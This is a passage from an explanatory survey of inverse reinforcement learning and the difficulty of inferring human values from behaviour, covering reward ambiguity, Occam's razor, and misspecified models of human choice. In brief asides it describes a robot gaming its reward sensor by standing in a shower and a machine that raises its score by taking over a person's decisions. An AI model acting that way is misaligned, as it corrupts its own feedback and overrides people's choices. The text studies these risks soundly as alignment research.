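| 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.73 | −0.46 |
| 2 | 0.88 | −0.76 |
| 3 | 0.95 | −0.91 |

Each choice of cake multiplies the odds by *e*, about 2.7. If the person then had salad once, the probability would drop back to 0.88, so a single slip changes the estimate only slightly. With a β of 3, one choice of cake would be as informative as three are here.

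The calculation also depends on what else the person could have done. If the salad had sold out, choosing cake would not be evidence for either hypothesis, because both predict it with certainty. An observer who didn't know the salad had sold out would still count the choice as evidence. This is why Russell's definition includes a model of the environment.

The last column of the table matters if a machine has to order dessert for this person. Ramachandran and Amir prove that a machine unsure which reward function is right does best on average by planning for the mean of the candidates. In this example, the machine would order cake after a single observation.

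In a larger problem, each state may have its own unknown reward, and computing Q for any candidate reward function requires solving a planning problem, so IRL has to plan many times. Ramachandran and Amir's algorithm reduces this computation by moving between neighbouring reward functions and replanning only when the best policy changes. On random problems with 10 to 1,000 states, it recovered the rewards of simulated agents more accurately than Ng and Russell's method. They also show that, when an optimal policy is known in full, Ng and Russell's method amounts to picking the most probable reward function under a prior that favours rewards near zero.

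Maximum-entropy IRL is closely related. In a world without chance, it makes the probability of each history proportional to the exponential of that history's total reward. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the causal version the most popular formulation of IRL.

### What one environment leaves open

Suppose the learner has unlimited data and knows exactly how the person plans. Three things about the reward function still remain open.

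Behaviour alone doesn't determine the scale of the reward function. An optimal planner behaves identically if every reward doubles. A Boltzmann-rational person's choices depend on β multiplied by the difference in value between the options, so a difference of 3 with a β of 1 produces the same choice probabilities as a difference of 1 with a β of 3. A learner that knows β can infer the difference from how often the person picks the worse option, but if the person never does, it can infer only which option they prefer.

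Shaping causes more trouble. Suppose a person leaves home each morning either by a path through the park, which comes out at a bakery, or by the street, which comes out at a supermarket. They take the path 73% of the time, and β is 1. They may enjoy the park, so that walking there has a reward of 1. Or they may not care about the park but get a reward of 1.11 from the bakery one step later, which at a γ of 0.9 is worth 1 when they set out. Both explanations predict 73%. The first reward function is the second plus a shaping bonus of the safe kind described earlier, so observing more mornings can't distinguish them.

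Cao and colleagues work out how large this ambiguity is. They study an agent that gets a small bonus for acting unpredictably, which makes its best policy follow a Boltzmann formula. Pick any number v(s) for each state. Then the reward function

R(s, a) = (1/β) log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (the sum over s′ of T(s, a, s′) × v(s′))

produces exactly the policy π, and every reward function that produces π has this form. With 20 states and four actions in each, there are 80 rewards to find. The policy supplies only 60 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. The other 20 are the free choices of *v*.

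If every v(s) is 0, the reward for an action is the logarithm of how often the person takes it, divided by β. On this account, the person never looks ahead and likes doing what they do. This reward function fits any policy that gives every action some chance, so the data can't rule it out. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) starts from it and then picks one reward function by adding an assumption that doesn't come from the data, such as a reward of zero for doing nothing. Economists have long done the same in models of repeated choice. The assumption is sensible when a company decides whether to replace an engine, but it is harder to justify for a person, since doing nothing can be restful or miserable.

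The learner also gets little information about states the person avoids. With a β of 1 and two options, a person picks one that is 10 worse about once in 22,000 choices, and one that is 1,000 worse practically never. After a few years of mornings, the two look the same in the data. Our walker has never jumped into the canal, which could mean that they dislike cold water or that they can't swim. The difference matters for a machine choosing between a short icy towpath and a longer dry road. If no action leads to a state, even unlimited data contains no information about its reward. In the earlier railway junction example, one wrong number for a state that people would always avoid was enough to cause a crash.

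### Watching the same person elsewhere

Roadworks could reveal whether a person takes the path because they like the park or because they want bread. Suppose that for a week the path leads to the supermarket and the street leads to the bakery. A person who likes the park would still take the path 73% of the time, while a person who wants bread would take it 27% of the time.

A change in patience would also help distinguish the bread lover from the park lover. If γ fell to 0.3, the bread lover would take the original path only 58% of the time, because the bread comes later, while the park lover would still take it 73% of the time.

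Cao and colleagues prove that this works in general. If the learner sees policies for the same reward function in two sufficiently different environments, or under two suitable discount factors, it can recover the reward function up to a constant added at every step, which does not affect behaviour. Two environments are sufficiently different if, whenever a choice of *v* in one and a choice of *v* in the other make the same change to each reward, at least one of the two choices is constant across states. Environments that barely meet this condition are of little practical use, since small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the inferred reward function.

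The theorem assumes that the learner knows β, which fixes the scale. It also allows for cases where no reward function fits both environments. The learner would then know that the person's rewards had changed or that its assumptions about how they plan were wrong. It can't detect this from a single environment, because some reward function always fits.

Waiting for events such as roadworks to reveal more about a person's objective is slow. In 2017 Amin, Jiang and Singh studied a machine that acts for a person in a series of tasks. Whenever the machine surprises the person by acting worse than they would have, the person demonstrates what they wanted. The aim is to minimise these surprises.

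*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) lets the learner choose where to see the next demonstration. The learner first cycles through the available environments until it has a rough estimate of the reward function. It then selects the environment where a demonstration should reveal the most about what earlier ones left unclear. With the walker, it would select the diverted route rather than another ordinary morning.

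Villin and colleagues prove that the value lost by planning with the estimated reward function shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n* after *n* rounds, even in the worst of the available environments. This rate doesn't depend on the number of environments. In their experiments, the method matched the alternatives with up to five times fewer demonstrations. The learner has to know the expert's β and the features that determine the reward, leaving only the features' weights to estimate. If the expert is less reliable than the learner assumes, the guarantee weakens in proportion to the expert's errors. The learner still can't rule out shaping that is consistent with the expert's behaviour in every available environment, or determine the rewards of states that are unreachable in all of them.

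This approach suits a robotics laboratory, where changing an object's weight or friction costs less than paying an operator for another demonstration. It also suits a driving simulator. It is much less useful for learning what someone wants from a career or a marriage, because nobody can rerun those under different conditions.

### Demonstrators who fall short

Two papers from 2026 infer rewards from people who are not experts. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, consider several people with different weaknesses. For each person, the learner is given a limit on how much value their behaviour loses compared with the best policy. The learner keeps every reward function under which all of them stay within their limits.

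Suppose cake, pie and salad have the same rewards for Ann as for Ben, and the three rewards add up to 1. Ann has cake at half her meals and pie at the rest, while Ben has cake at half of his and salad at the rest. The learner assumes that each loses at most 0.1 per meal on average, compared with always having the food with the highest reward. Rewards of 0.5 for cake, 0.5 for pie and 0 for salad would make Ann's behaviour perfect, but Ben would average 0.25 when he could have had 0.5, so the learner rejects them. It keeps rewards of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 as a possibility, since each person then loses only 0.05.

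Adding a demonstrator can shrink the set of candidate reward functions but never enlarge it. Kim and colleagues prove that this set can come close to the one an optimal demonstrator would give, even if no real demonstrator is nearly optimal, provided that the demonstrators together expose the faults of the wrong candidates. They also construct cases in which maximum-entropy IRL keeps a fixed error no matter how good the data become. Such methods tend to assign high rewards to whatever people do often, including habitual mistakes.

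The method doesn't remove the trivial solution. A reward function that rewards everything equally always fits the limits, because nobody loses anything under it, so the learner needs another rule for choosing among the reward functions that remain. Setting the limits is a bigger difficulty. If someone sets Ben's maximum loss at 0.01 when he actually loses 0.05, the learner will reject the true reward function. Setting a safe limit requires some idea of how well Ben is doing, which is hard to judge without knowing what he wants. It may be feasible when outsiders can test skill, as with trainee surgeons or robot operators.

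*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies people who are still finding out what they like. Its example is a film recommender whose user tries several genres before settling on thrillers. What the recommender can infer about the user's preferences depends on how the user learns them.

Suppose first that the user's average regret per film shrinks towards zero, and that we know nothing else about them. The recommender can then learn which genre is best by predicting that the user will repeat their last choice. But no method is guaranteed to recover how much they like each genre. Once they watch only thrillers, their behaviour no longer shows whether they like comedies almost as much or far less.

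Now suppose the user is Boltzmann-rational and their estimates of the genres' values gradually approach the truth. They never stop watching the genres they like less. If they end up choosing thrillers 67% of the time, comedies 24% and documentaries 9%, then with β = 1, the logarithms of those shares put the value of thrillers about 1 above that of comedies, and comedies about 1 above documentaries. Early experiments distort the shares less as the record gets longer. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that the recommender can recover the values this way, once it fixes their sum.

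The second user makes more errors, but their preferences are easier to infer because the recommender has an exact model of those errors and can work backwards from it. For the first user, it has only the assumption that they improve. The positive result therefore relies on a precise assumption about people's mistakes, which may not fit real viewers, who may watch a comedy because a friend chose it.

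### Why not just copy?

A machine could instead learn to copy what the person does, without inferring a reward function. Researchers call this behaviour cloning, and it is often simpler. It needs no theory of how people plan, and it avoids the risk of misinterpreting the person's goal.

The usual argument for inferring a reward function is that it carries over to new circumstances. A machine that has learned "take the park path" will follow the diversion to the supermarket and come back without bread, while one that has learned "get bread" will take the street. Ramachandran and Amir describe the reward function as the most succinct, robust and transferable representation of a task. Cao and colleagues connect this with a 1976 argument by the economist Robert Lucas. He warned that a model fitted to people's past decisions will give wrong predictions about the effects of a new government policy,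 because people change how they decide when the policy changes.

The ambiguity of rewards weakens this argument considerably. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* shows that, while the environment and the discount factor stay the same, every reward function that fits the behaviour implies the same difference in value between any two policies. This includes the trivial one built from the logarithms of the person's choice probabilities. The exact reward function matters when the environment changes, but data from a single environment can't determine it. A machine that wrongly inferred that the walker loves the park would do no better during the roadworks than one that had copied their route. So the case for IRL over copying is strongest when the learner has seen the person act under varied conditions.

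An inferred reward function is also useful when nothing changes, because a planner can use it to do better than the person it was inferred from. If the Boltzmann model is right, the person who picks cake 73% of the time would be happier with cake every time. A copy of their policy serves them salad 27% of the time, while a planner with the inferred reward function always serves cake. But if they like some variety, those salads were not mistakes, and the planner does worse than the copy.

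### Narrow and ambitious value learning

How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the machine is for. Arbital's *Ambitious vs. narrow value learning*, an essay by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, describes two extremes. A narrow value learner learns the limited goals a person is pursuing at the moment, such as arranging an appointment, and helps with those. An ambitious one learns the person's preferences about the very long term, so it could keep pursuing their goals if they died tomorrow. Over months or years, it might do things that look nothing like what the person would have done, because it expects these to serve their real aims better.

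For a narrow task, a reward function can be wrong in many ways without doing harm. An assistant that books appointments doesn't need to know whether its user values punctuality for its own sake or for their career, as long as both lead to the same calendar. The user still controls the larger plan and can correct it when circumstances change. Much IRL research has similarly narrow goals. Rohin Shah points out in *What is ambitious value learning?* that a lot of it aims at imitation, which at best matches human performance.

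In ambitious value learning, a machine would infer a utility function that captures what people care about, then optimise it more capably than they can. *The Value Learning Problem* (Soares, 2015) compares this to teaching a computer to recognise cats. Nobody can write down a rule that picks out the cats in a video, but a program can learn to do it from examples, and perhaps a program could learn what is valuable in the same way.

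Soares imagines training data in which scenes of happy people have high ratings and scenes of suffering have low ones. A learner might conclude that anything human-shaped that professes happiness is valuable, and a powerful one might then build mechanical dolls. The data would not contradict this conclusion, because nobody thought to include a doll with a low rating. This is the problem of unvisited states again, but it is worse here than in recognising cats, because the machine seeks those states out, whereas an image classifier only has to label what people show it.

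In another of Soares's examples, programmers want a machine to make diamond, which they define as carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. The machine later replaces its atomic physics with a theory of protons, neutrons and electrons. Unless it can work out that a nucleus with six protons is what the programmers meant by carbon, it will find no diamond and have nothing to pursue. The theorems on IRL avoid this difficulty by assuming that the learner and the person share a fixed list of states, but a machine that learns more about the world than its teachers will need states that no such list contains.

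Shah asks whether ambitious value learning could work even in principle, and supposes that the machine can place a person in any simulated world, with fake memories of the life that led up to it, and observe what they do. This takes the method of varied environments to its limit, because the machine would have the person's complete policy, which specifies how they would behave in every situation.

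To do better than the person it learns from, a machine has to distinguish the choices that express what the person wants from those that are mistakes. Every method in this section does this by assuming something about the person's planner, either that it is optimal, that it follows the Boltzmann formula with a known β, or that it loses no more than a stated amount.

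## When nothing is known about how the person plans

A learner might avoid assumptions about the planner by inferring how a person plans at the same time as what they want. Christiano examines this approach with a thought experiment called the easy goal inference problem. The learner has unlimited computing power and, as in Shah's simulations, the person's complete policy as a table. It has to find any reasonable approximation to what the person wants.

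The problem is easy only in that there are no further experiments to run. Christiano still considers it wide open, even for a person making fairly simple decisions in a toy world.

### Why prediction is not enough

A machine that follows this table will imitate the person perfectly, including any blunders at chess. It can do better than the person only with a model of the person's errors, so Christiano calls that model "the main affair". The model determines which parts of the person's behaviour the machine should keep and which it should discard.

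Making a model's predictions more accurate, which is how researchers usually improve it, doesn't help here. Suppose a man drinks six cups of coffee a day. He may like coffee that much, or he may want only two cups and lack the willpower to stop. Both accounts can predict his behaviour exactly, but a machine that uses the first will keep the pot full, while one that uses the second will put it away after breakfast.

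The error models in IRL tend to be very simple, such as random noise in the observations or the Boltzmann formula. That formula is an odd description of a limited mind because, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues point out, a person would need perfect estimates of the value of every option to follow it exactly. Christiano argues that human decisions come from a tangle of processes produced by evolution, rather than from a rational agent with some noise added. The best principled answer to what the brain optimises may therefore be reproductive success, which is not the answer anyone is looking for. He expects describing how people fall short of their goals to be about as hard as describing everything they do.

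A rough error model can be good enough in a narrow domain. For example, a driver who drifts out of the lane almost certainly didn't mean to. Christiano thinks goal inference can work for driving from one place to another, but probably not for designing a city or running a company.

### Any goal fits any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that a learner cannot solve the problem from data about behaviour without further assumptions. Like Christiano, they suppose that the learner knows the person's whole policy, π. The learner then looks for a decomposition of π into a planner *p* and a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

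The first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy, given a suitable planner. The one-line proof is to choose, for any policy, the planner that returns that policy whatever reward function it receives. Someone who always picks cake might therefore detest cake and have a planner that picks it regardless.

In the earlier example of the park and the bakery, a second environment could show which one the walker cared about, because the learner knew how the walker planned. When the planner is unknown, a second environment doesn't settle the matter, since the planner can be just as arbitrary there. Bayes' theorem runs into the same gap. To judge a reward function by how well it predicts behaviour, the learner has to average over possible planners:

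P(π | R) = the sum over planners p of P(π | R, p) × P(p)

This can't be calculated until someone supplies P(p), the probability of each planner. Armstrong and Mindermann compare the situation to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is.

A machine that doesn't know the reward function can guarantee little, even if it only tries to limit the damage, as Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. They study agents whose reward signal may be faulty, such as a house robot that gets the maximum reading by standing in the shower, where water short-circuits its sensor. The robot can't tell which reading is false, the one from the shower or the one from baking cakes. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to people by treating a person's behaviour as a distorted signal of what that person wants.

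Suppose a machine orders dessert for ten days for someone who likes either cake or salad. The dessert they like is worth 1 and the other is worth 0. Ordering cake every day risks a regret of 10, while alternating gives a regret of 5 in either case. No plan can guarantee a regret below 5, because the regrets in the two cases always add up to 10.

The general proof pairs each reward function with its negative, under which the best policy becomes the worst. The machine's regrets under the two add up to the difference between the best and worst results, so the larger regret is at least half that difference. Whatever the machine does, its regret under some reward function is therefore at least half the largest regret possible.

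This is the worst case over all reward functions, including absurd ones, and it doesn't mean that a machine will typically do so badly. Everitt and colleagues get better results by assuming that the signal is reliable in some states and faulty in only a limited number of others.

### Three degenerate decompositions

Statisticians usually choose among the infinitely many curves that pass through a set of points by preferring simple ones. The same preference, known as Occam's razor, might rule out a planner that picks cake regardless of what the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. They construct three decompositions, which they call degenerate, that fit any policy and are nearly as simple as any decomposition can be.

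| Planner | Reward function | What a machine maximising this reward would do |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: returns π whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Anything at all |
| Greedy: takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what π prescribes, 0 otherwise | Keep the person's behaviour exactly as it is |
| Anti-greedy: takes the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what π prescribes, 0 otherwise | Stop the person from acting as they would |

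Each of these contains the whole of π, and so does every other decomposition, in the sense that applying its planner to its reward function produces π. So the enormous complexity of a human policy is no reason to expect these to be longer than the others.

Suppose the shortest possible decomposition takes 1,000,000 bits. Adding the instruction "apply the planner to the reward function", which takes perhaps 100 bits, turns it into a program for π. Another instruction of perhaps 200 bits turns π into any of the three decompositions in the table. Each of them therefore takes at most 1,000,300 bits.

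Other measures of simplicity don't exclude them either. If only the reward function has to be short, no reward function is shorter than one that gives 0 for everything. If only the planner has to be short, it is hard to find a shorter one than the greedy planner. Requiring the two to be about equally complex excludes all three, but then a learner can use the indifferent planner in some situations and the greedy one in the rest.

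Running time doesn't reliably rule out the greedy or indifferent planner either. The greedy planner has to run π once for every available action to look up the rewards, but a planner that can read the reward function's program could recognise what it does and run π only once. The indifferent planner doesn't need these repeated runs because it ignores the reward function.

### Reversing both signs

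Another construction starts from a sensible decomposition and turns it upside down. For any planner *p*, Armstrong and Mindermann define −p as the planner that does with R what *p* would do with −R. If the reward function also changes sign, the two reversals cancel:

−p(−R) = p(R) = π

In the earlier cake example, a learner that assumed the person was Boltzmann-rational became 95% sure, after three choices of cake, that salad is worth −1 to them. A reversed version of that planner is more likely to pick worse options, so someone for whom salad is worth +1 would pick cake 73% of the time. A learner that assumes the reversed planner becomes 95% sure, from the same three choices, that salad is worth +1, and a machine acting on that conclusion would bring the person salad every day.

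A learner that starts with no view about the planner gives all four combinations equal probability.

| Planner | Value of salad | Chance of three cakes | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | −1 | 0.39 | 48% |
| Boltzmann | +1 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Reversed | +1 | 0.39 | 48% |
| Reversed | −1 | 0.02 | 2% |

Either the person likes cake and picks what they like, or they like salad and their planner is reversed. Their choices fit both explanations equally well, so the learner still assigns even odds to their liking salad. If it had started with a 1% chance that the planner was reversed, that chance would still be 1% after the person had chosen cake a thousand times.

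Reversing the signs of both the planner and the utility function adds very little to the length of a program, so simplicity hardly helps to identify the right sign, and could even favour the wrong one. Control theorists write planners that minimise a cost, and these are just as short as planners that maximise a reward. If the shortest description of a person's brain contained a procedure that minimises certain numbers, those numbers would be costs. A machine that mistook them for rewards would maximise what the person's brain minimises.

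### The unproved step

These proofs show that the degenerate decompositions are close to the shortest, but not that Occam's razor would select one of them. In the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a hypothesis's probability, so a difference of 300 bits changes the odds by a factor of about 10^90. The razor will therefore select a sensible decomposition over the degenerate ones if it is the shortest by that margin, and all but exclude it if it is thousands of bits longer than they are.

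Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible decomposition is longer. They can't prove this without a formal definition of "sensible", which would probably solve the original problem. They offer three arguments instead.

First, human irrationality is complicated. A full account of a person's planner would have to specify, for example, how strongly an irrelevant number affects what that person will pay for chocolates and, separately, for wine.

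They also argue that judgements about rationality depend on who makes them. Joan Miller (1984) found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky's subjects disagreed about the Allais problem, and some changed their minds. A decomposition would therefore contain information that is not in π, about the person who made it.

Their last argument is that people have studied rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple procedure that separates goals from mistakes.

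All three are open to objection. Human behaviour is complex, so a sensible decomposition can be very complex and still be its simplest explanation. If people act by pursuing goals with a limited planner, the shortest program for π may consist of that planner and those goals. The degenerate decompositions would then contain the sensible one with a little added.

Extra information also need not make a description longer. A program that prints a billion digits of the square root of 2 contains a method that isn't in the digits themselves, yet the program is far shorter than the digits. The search is long, but physicists haven't finished theirs either, and few people conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics.

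Physics also allows degenerate decompositions, such as dividing the history of the universe into laws that do nothing and initial conditions that list every event. If simplicity can exclude that division, it might also exclude a model in which a person wants nothing and their planner lists every action.

In *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, Armstrong discusses the comparison with physics by imagining a theory in which invisible angels push particles around exactly as general relativity predicts. No observation could distinguish this theory from relativity, so an engineer could use either and get the same answers. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also agree on every observation, but machines that maximise them will do very different things. A commenter gave the example of a machine that decides people who avoid heroin are making a mistake, because people who try it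 behave as if they want it.

The example of the angels shows that a wrong choice matters more for preferences than for physics, but not that choosing by simplicity would lead to the wrong choice. A better defence of the conjecture uses the record of a person's mistakes. A sensible decomposition determines how much value the person loses in every situation, and this record is long and irregular. The person never loses anything under the first two degenerate decompositions, and loses 1 at every step under the third. A program that yields both π and an irregular record of mistakes has to be longer than a program for π alone, unless some short procedure derives the record from π. Nobody has found such a procedure or shown that none exists.

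The results also depend on the programming language. Someone could design a language that expresses the sensible decomposition in a single character and needs pages for everything else. For any two languages, the lengths of their shortest descriptions of the same thing differ by at most a fixed amount, but that amount can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann limit their claims to languages that can briefly express operations such as applying a function or changing a sign. Ordinary programming languages can do this. To design the one-character language, someone would already have to know the sensible decomposition.

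The reversal of signs is a problem even if the conjecture is false. If reversing the sensible decomposition takes ten extra bits, the sensible version is about 1,000 times as likely under a simplicity prior, and further observation would not improve those odds.

### Evidence from the brain and from speech

A policy shows what a person does, but not how they arrive at it. Armstrong and Mindermann illustrate this with a poker game. Alice has a full house, and Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls instead of folding. She may want money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his manner that he has the tens. The two possible reward functions are exact opposites in this situation.

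If Alice were a computer program, reading the code might settle the question. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. But this relies on the programmer having named the variables accurately. A brain has no such labels, so deciding which activity represents a chance of winning takes further assumptions.

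People build partial mental models of situations and mark some outcomes in them as better than others. In the comments on *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong suggested looking to these marks as the raw material of preferences. A commenter replied that when Alice imagines what Bob is thinking, her brain also models Bob's marks, which a scan would have to distinguish from her own. The commenter expected most neuroscientists to say their methods weren't good enough for this and weren't improving very fast. Armstrong accepted that neuroscience was, for the moment, mainly at the science-fiction end of the available methods.

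Asking Alice what she wants doesn't avoid the problem, because her answers are behaviour too and the full policy already includes them. The reversed planner that makes a salad lover pick cake also makes them say that they prefer cake. To learn from the answers, a machine has to assume that people usually tell the truth about what they want, and have some idea of when they don't. *Figuring out what Alice wants part I* contrasts a sober, relaxed person confiding in a computer with an insecurely employed worker on stage in front of the whole office. Most people know which of the two to believe because they already have a view of how people behave.

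The same post recommends looking for regret, which indicates that things turned out differently than the person expected. Regret is useful evidence if the learner can recognise it and treats it as a sign of a mistake. Both conditions require assumptions that the behaviour alone does not establish.

Manipulation makes behaviour even harder to interpret. If an advertisement leads a man to buy a watch, he may have come to want it, or the advertisement may have bypassed his judgement. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a machine overrides someone's reward function when it puts them in a situation where they act badly by that function's standard. They point out that this definition has no natural zero point, so failing to make the man perfectly rational would also count as an override. Even a machine that knew his reward function exactly could raise its score by taking over his decisions, because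 he makes mistakes. Their mathematics does not yet represent his interest in deciding for himself.

### Known goals and unknown beliefs

The poker example has two unknowns, what Alice wants and what she believes about Bob's cards. A learner that knew one could often work out the other. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a study of professional tennis players that assumes a server gets a reward of 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it, which is fairly safe at that level. With some restrictions on the form of the players' beliefs, the researchers could infer how servers thought their choice of serve affected their chances of winning.

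An observer who knows an agent's goal can't always work out its beliefs. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) assume that an AI system's objective is known, that the system picks the best action according to its beliefs, and that it correctly predicts the effects of its actions in the environment where it has been observed. Even then, its behaviour in that environment only partly determines what it will do elsewhere.

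In the main example, a medical system chooses between two treatments, A and B. Patients have one of two blood pressure levels. Among the 40% at the first level, A helps half and B helps everyone. Among the 60% at the second, each treatment helps a third. The system therefore prescribes B.

Doctors then consider using it for patients on a second drug that puts everyone's blood pressure at the first level. The data don't show how the 60% would respond to either treatment in that case.

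| What the system believes about the 60% | Share of all patients A would help | Share of all patients B would help | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| B would help two-thirds of them and A none | 20% | 80% | B |
| A would help all of them and B none | 80% | 40% | A |

Both beliefs fit everything the system has done so far. Its behaviour does narrow the possibilities, since the share of patients it expects B to help can't be more than 40 percentage points below the share for A. Watching it in more environments can narrow them further.

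But suppose the system learns that something has changed the patients' blood pressure, but not how. Bellot and colleagues prove that an observer then can't use its past behaviour to rule out either treatment. They also prove that an observer can never tell from behaviour whether the system believes its decisions are fair, in the sense that a patient would have done equally well as a member of another group. And if the system is pursuing a proxy objective whose relation to the known objective is unknown, the observer can't infer its choices in the new environment at all.

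They wrote about AI systems, but a person's planner also includes beliefs about situations in which nobody has observed that person. This gap is less severe than the one Armstrong and Mindermann found, because more varied observations can reduce it.

### What people assume about each other

Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the theorems apply to human observers too, even though people largely agree when they judge one another's goals and mistakes. Nearly everyone thinks that drunk people make worse decisions, for example. Since no one can work out what counts as a mistake from behaviour alone, people who agree about mistakes must share some assumptions that they didn't learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions. They include beliefs about which reward functions are likely and about what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

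In practice, Alice's friends could soon find out whether she wanted money or Bob, for instance by watching what she did after glimpsing his cards. According to Armstrong, this works only because they never consider an Alice who wants Bob but always behaves like someone who wants money. Such an Alice is logically possible but doesn't fit anyone's idea of a human being.

Armstrong therefore describes value learning as "impossible in theory, but doable in practice". Researchers could extract the assumptions people already use and build them into the machine, instead of having to derive the right ones from first principles.

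One commenter objected that this is no easier than extracting preferences, because a person's way of judging others is also hidden and has to be inferred. Armstrong agreed but thought both tasks were possible. He also saw an advantage in learning the assumptions first, since they would help a machine understand everyone, whereas learning one person's values doesn't reveal anyone else's. Someone in the discussion also suggested that people understand others by simulating them, on the simple assumption that other humans are like themselves. A machine that works very differently from a human brain can't use that method.

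People can also agree and still be wrong. The commenter would reject any machine that served the values people currently attribute to someone, because those people may lack information or reason badly. And people agree much more readily that a drunk friend shouldn't drive than that a sober friend works too hard.

Assuming that people get what they want more often than they would by chance excludes the indifferent and reversed planners. It doesn't exclude the greedy decomposition, which treats every action as a complete success. Requiring a short reward function would exclude that one too, since its reward function contains the whole of π. But a learner with only these two assumptions might conclude that people's goal is money, which is simple to describe and which most people pursue with some skill, whatever they mean to spend it on. Further assumptions could exclude that answer as well,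 but any of them might be false, and a false one could exclude the person's real goals.

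## When the assumed model of human choice is wrong

A learner with a false model of how people choose can still predict their choices well. Jacob Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* explains that machine learning is good at predicting things it can observe, such as which drink a customer will buy. Good predictions don't guarantee a right answer about latent variables, the quantities it can't observe, such as how much the customer values each drink. In IRL the reward function is always a latent variable, so the learner can never check its answer against the true reward.

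### Good predictions, wrong values

A model is misspecified if no setting of its parameters reproduces the process that generated the data. Suppose someone fits a straight line to points on the curve y = x². If the points lie between x = 0 and x = 1, the best line has a slope of 1, and if they lie between 2 and 3, it has a slope of 5. Adding more points from the same range would not change either slope. Each line predicts well near its own points and badly elsewhere because the curve has no single slope.

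In Steinhardt's example, a customer likes cold drinks on warm days, but the data don't include the temperature. Suppose the customer buys iced tea on every hot day and hot tea on every cold day, and half the days are hot. Without the temperature, the best prediction for any day is a 50% chance of each tea. A learner that assumes Boltzmann choice will infer that the customer doesn't care which tea they get.

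In a later essay, Steinhardt and Evans list three things a learner can get wrong about a person: what they are able to do, what they know and what they are planning. Suppose someone walks to a café that has closed. If the learner assumes the person knew it was closed, it will infer that they wanted a walk. Someone who takes a drug widely known not to work may believe it works, have picked up the wrong pill or want the side effects, and each explanation implies a different preference. If someone keeps forgetting a password, a learner that doesn't account for forgetting may infer that they enjoy resetting it.

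Wrong assumptions about attention cause similar errors. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) considers drivers who have to avoid traffic cones and parked cars but may not notice everything on the road. If a driver crosses a patch of ice, an IRL learner that assumes unlimited attention can explain this by adding a reward for driving on ice.

Plans are hard to infer because they take so long to reach their goals. Suppose someone spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks will predict their behaviour correctly on 99% of days. A model that includes the goal could reach 100%, but if small errors in its account of the plan cause two wrong predictions, it scores 98% and looks worse.

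One objection is that the details would reveal the purpose, since people study for an exam differently from how they read for pleasure. Steinhardt and Evans find this reasonable, but they point out that a model closer to the mechanism doesn't always predict better. Linguists think of sentences as trees, yet language models that treated text as a sequence of words predicted the next word better than models built on trees. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving extra weight to the predictions most closely tied to the reward, which here would mean day 100.

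The available data make this harder. Internet companies have short records of many people, and their long records of individuals cover only what happens online. Such a record might show a student reading course notes every evening but not the exam or the internship that followed.

Steinhardt's general remedy is to judge an inferred value by whether it predicts well in many different situations, including ones that never occurred. He admits it is unclear how to train a model this way, because nobody observes the situations that didn't occur. A commenter replied that a capable enough learner would consider other kinds of model and soon notice that a curve fits better than a line. That works when the data show that the curve fits better, but not when a wrong account of someone's goals fits all their behaviour perfectly, which Armstrong and Mindermann proved is always possible.

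### Alice puts off a paper

Steinhardt and Evans use a simulation to show how much leaving one bias out of the model can matter. Alice has nine days to write a paper. Each day she can work, which has a utility of -1, or relax, which has a utility of 0. Finishing the paper brings a reward R, which shrinks very slightly with each day of delay. The learner knows the utility of working and must infer R. Alice relaxes for eight days and writes the paper on the ninth.

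An optimal planner would write the paper on the first day if it was worth the effort and never write it otherwise. If we assume Alice is one, every day she relaxes is evidence that she doesn't care about the paper. But people often leave things they care about until the last minute.

Hyperbolic discounting is a common explanation. It divides the value of anything *d* days away by 1 + *kd*, where *k* measures impatience. Someone who discounts this way may prefer $100 now to $110 tomorrow, but $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days. When the thirtieth day arrives, they change their mind and take the $100. The discount factor γ never produces this reversal, because each extra day of delay multiplies both values by the same number.

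Suppose *k* is 1, the paper is worth 2.5, and the reward comes the day after the work. To Alice, working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25. Working tomorrow is worth more, −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33, so she relaxes. The next day the same calculation gives the same answer. On the last day she can only choose between working, which is worth 0.25, and not working, which is worth 0, so she works.

Steinhardt and Evans compared two learners. The "Optimal" learner assumed that Alice planned optimally apart from an unknown amount of random noise. The "Possibly Discounting" learner also allowed for hyperbolic discounting with an unknown *k*. After Alice had relaxed for six days, the Optimal learner assigned a very high probability to the paper being worth less to her than the effort of writing it. The Possibly Discounting learner never assigned this a high probability.

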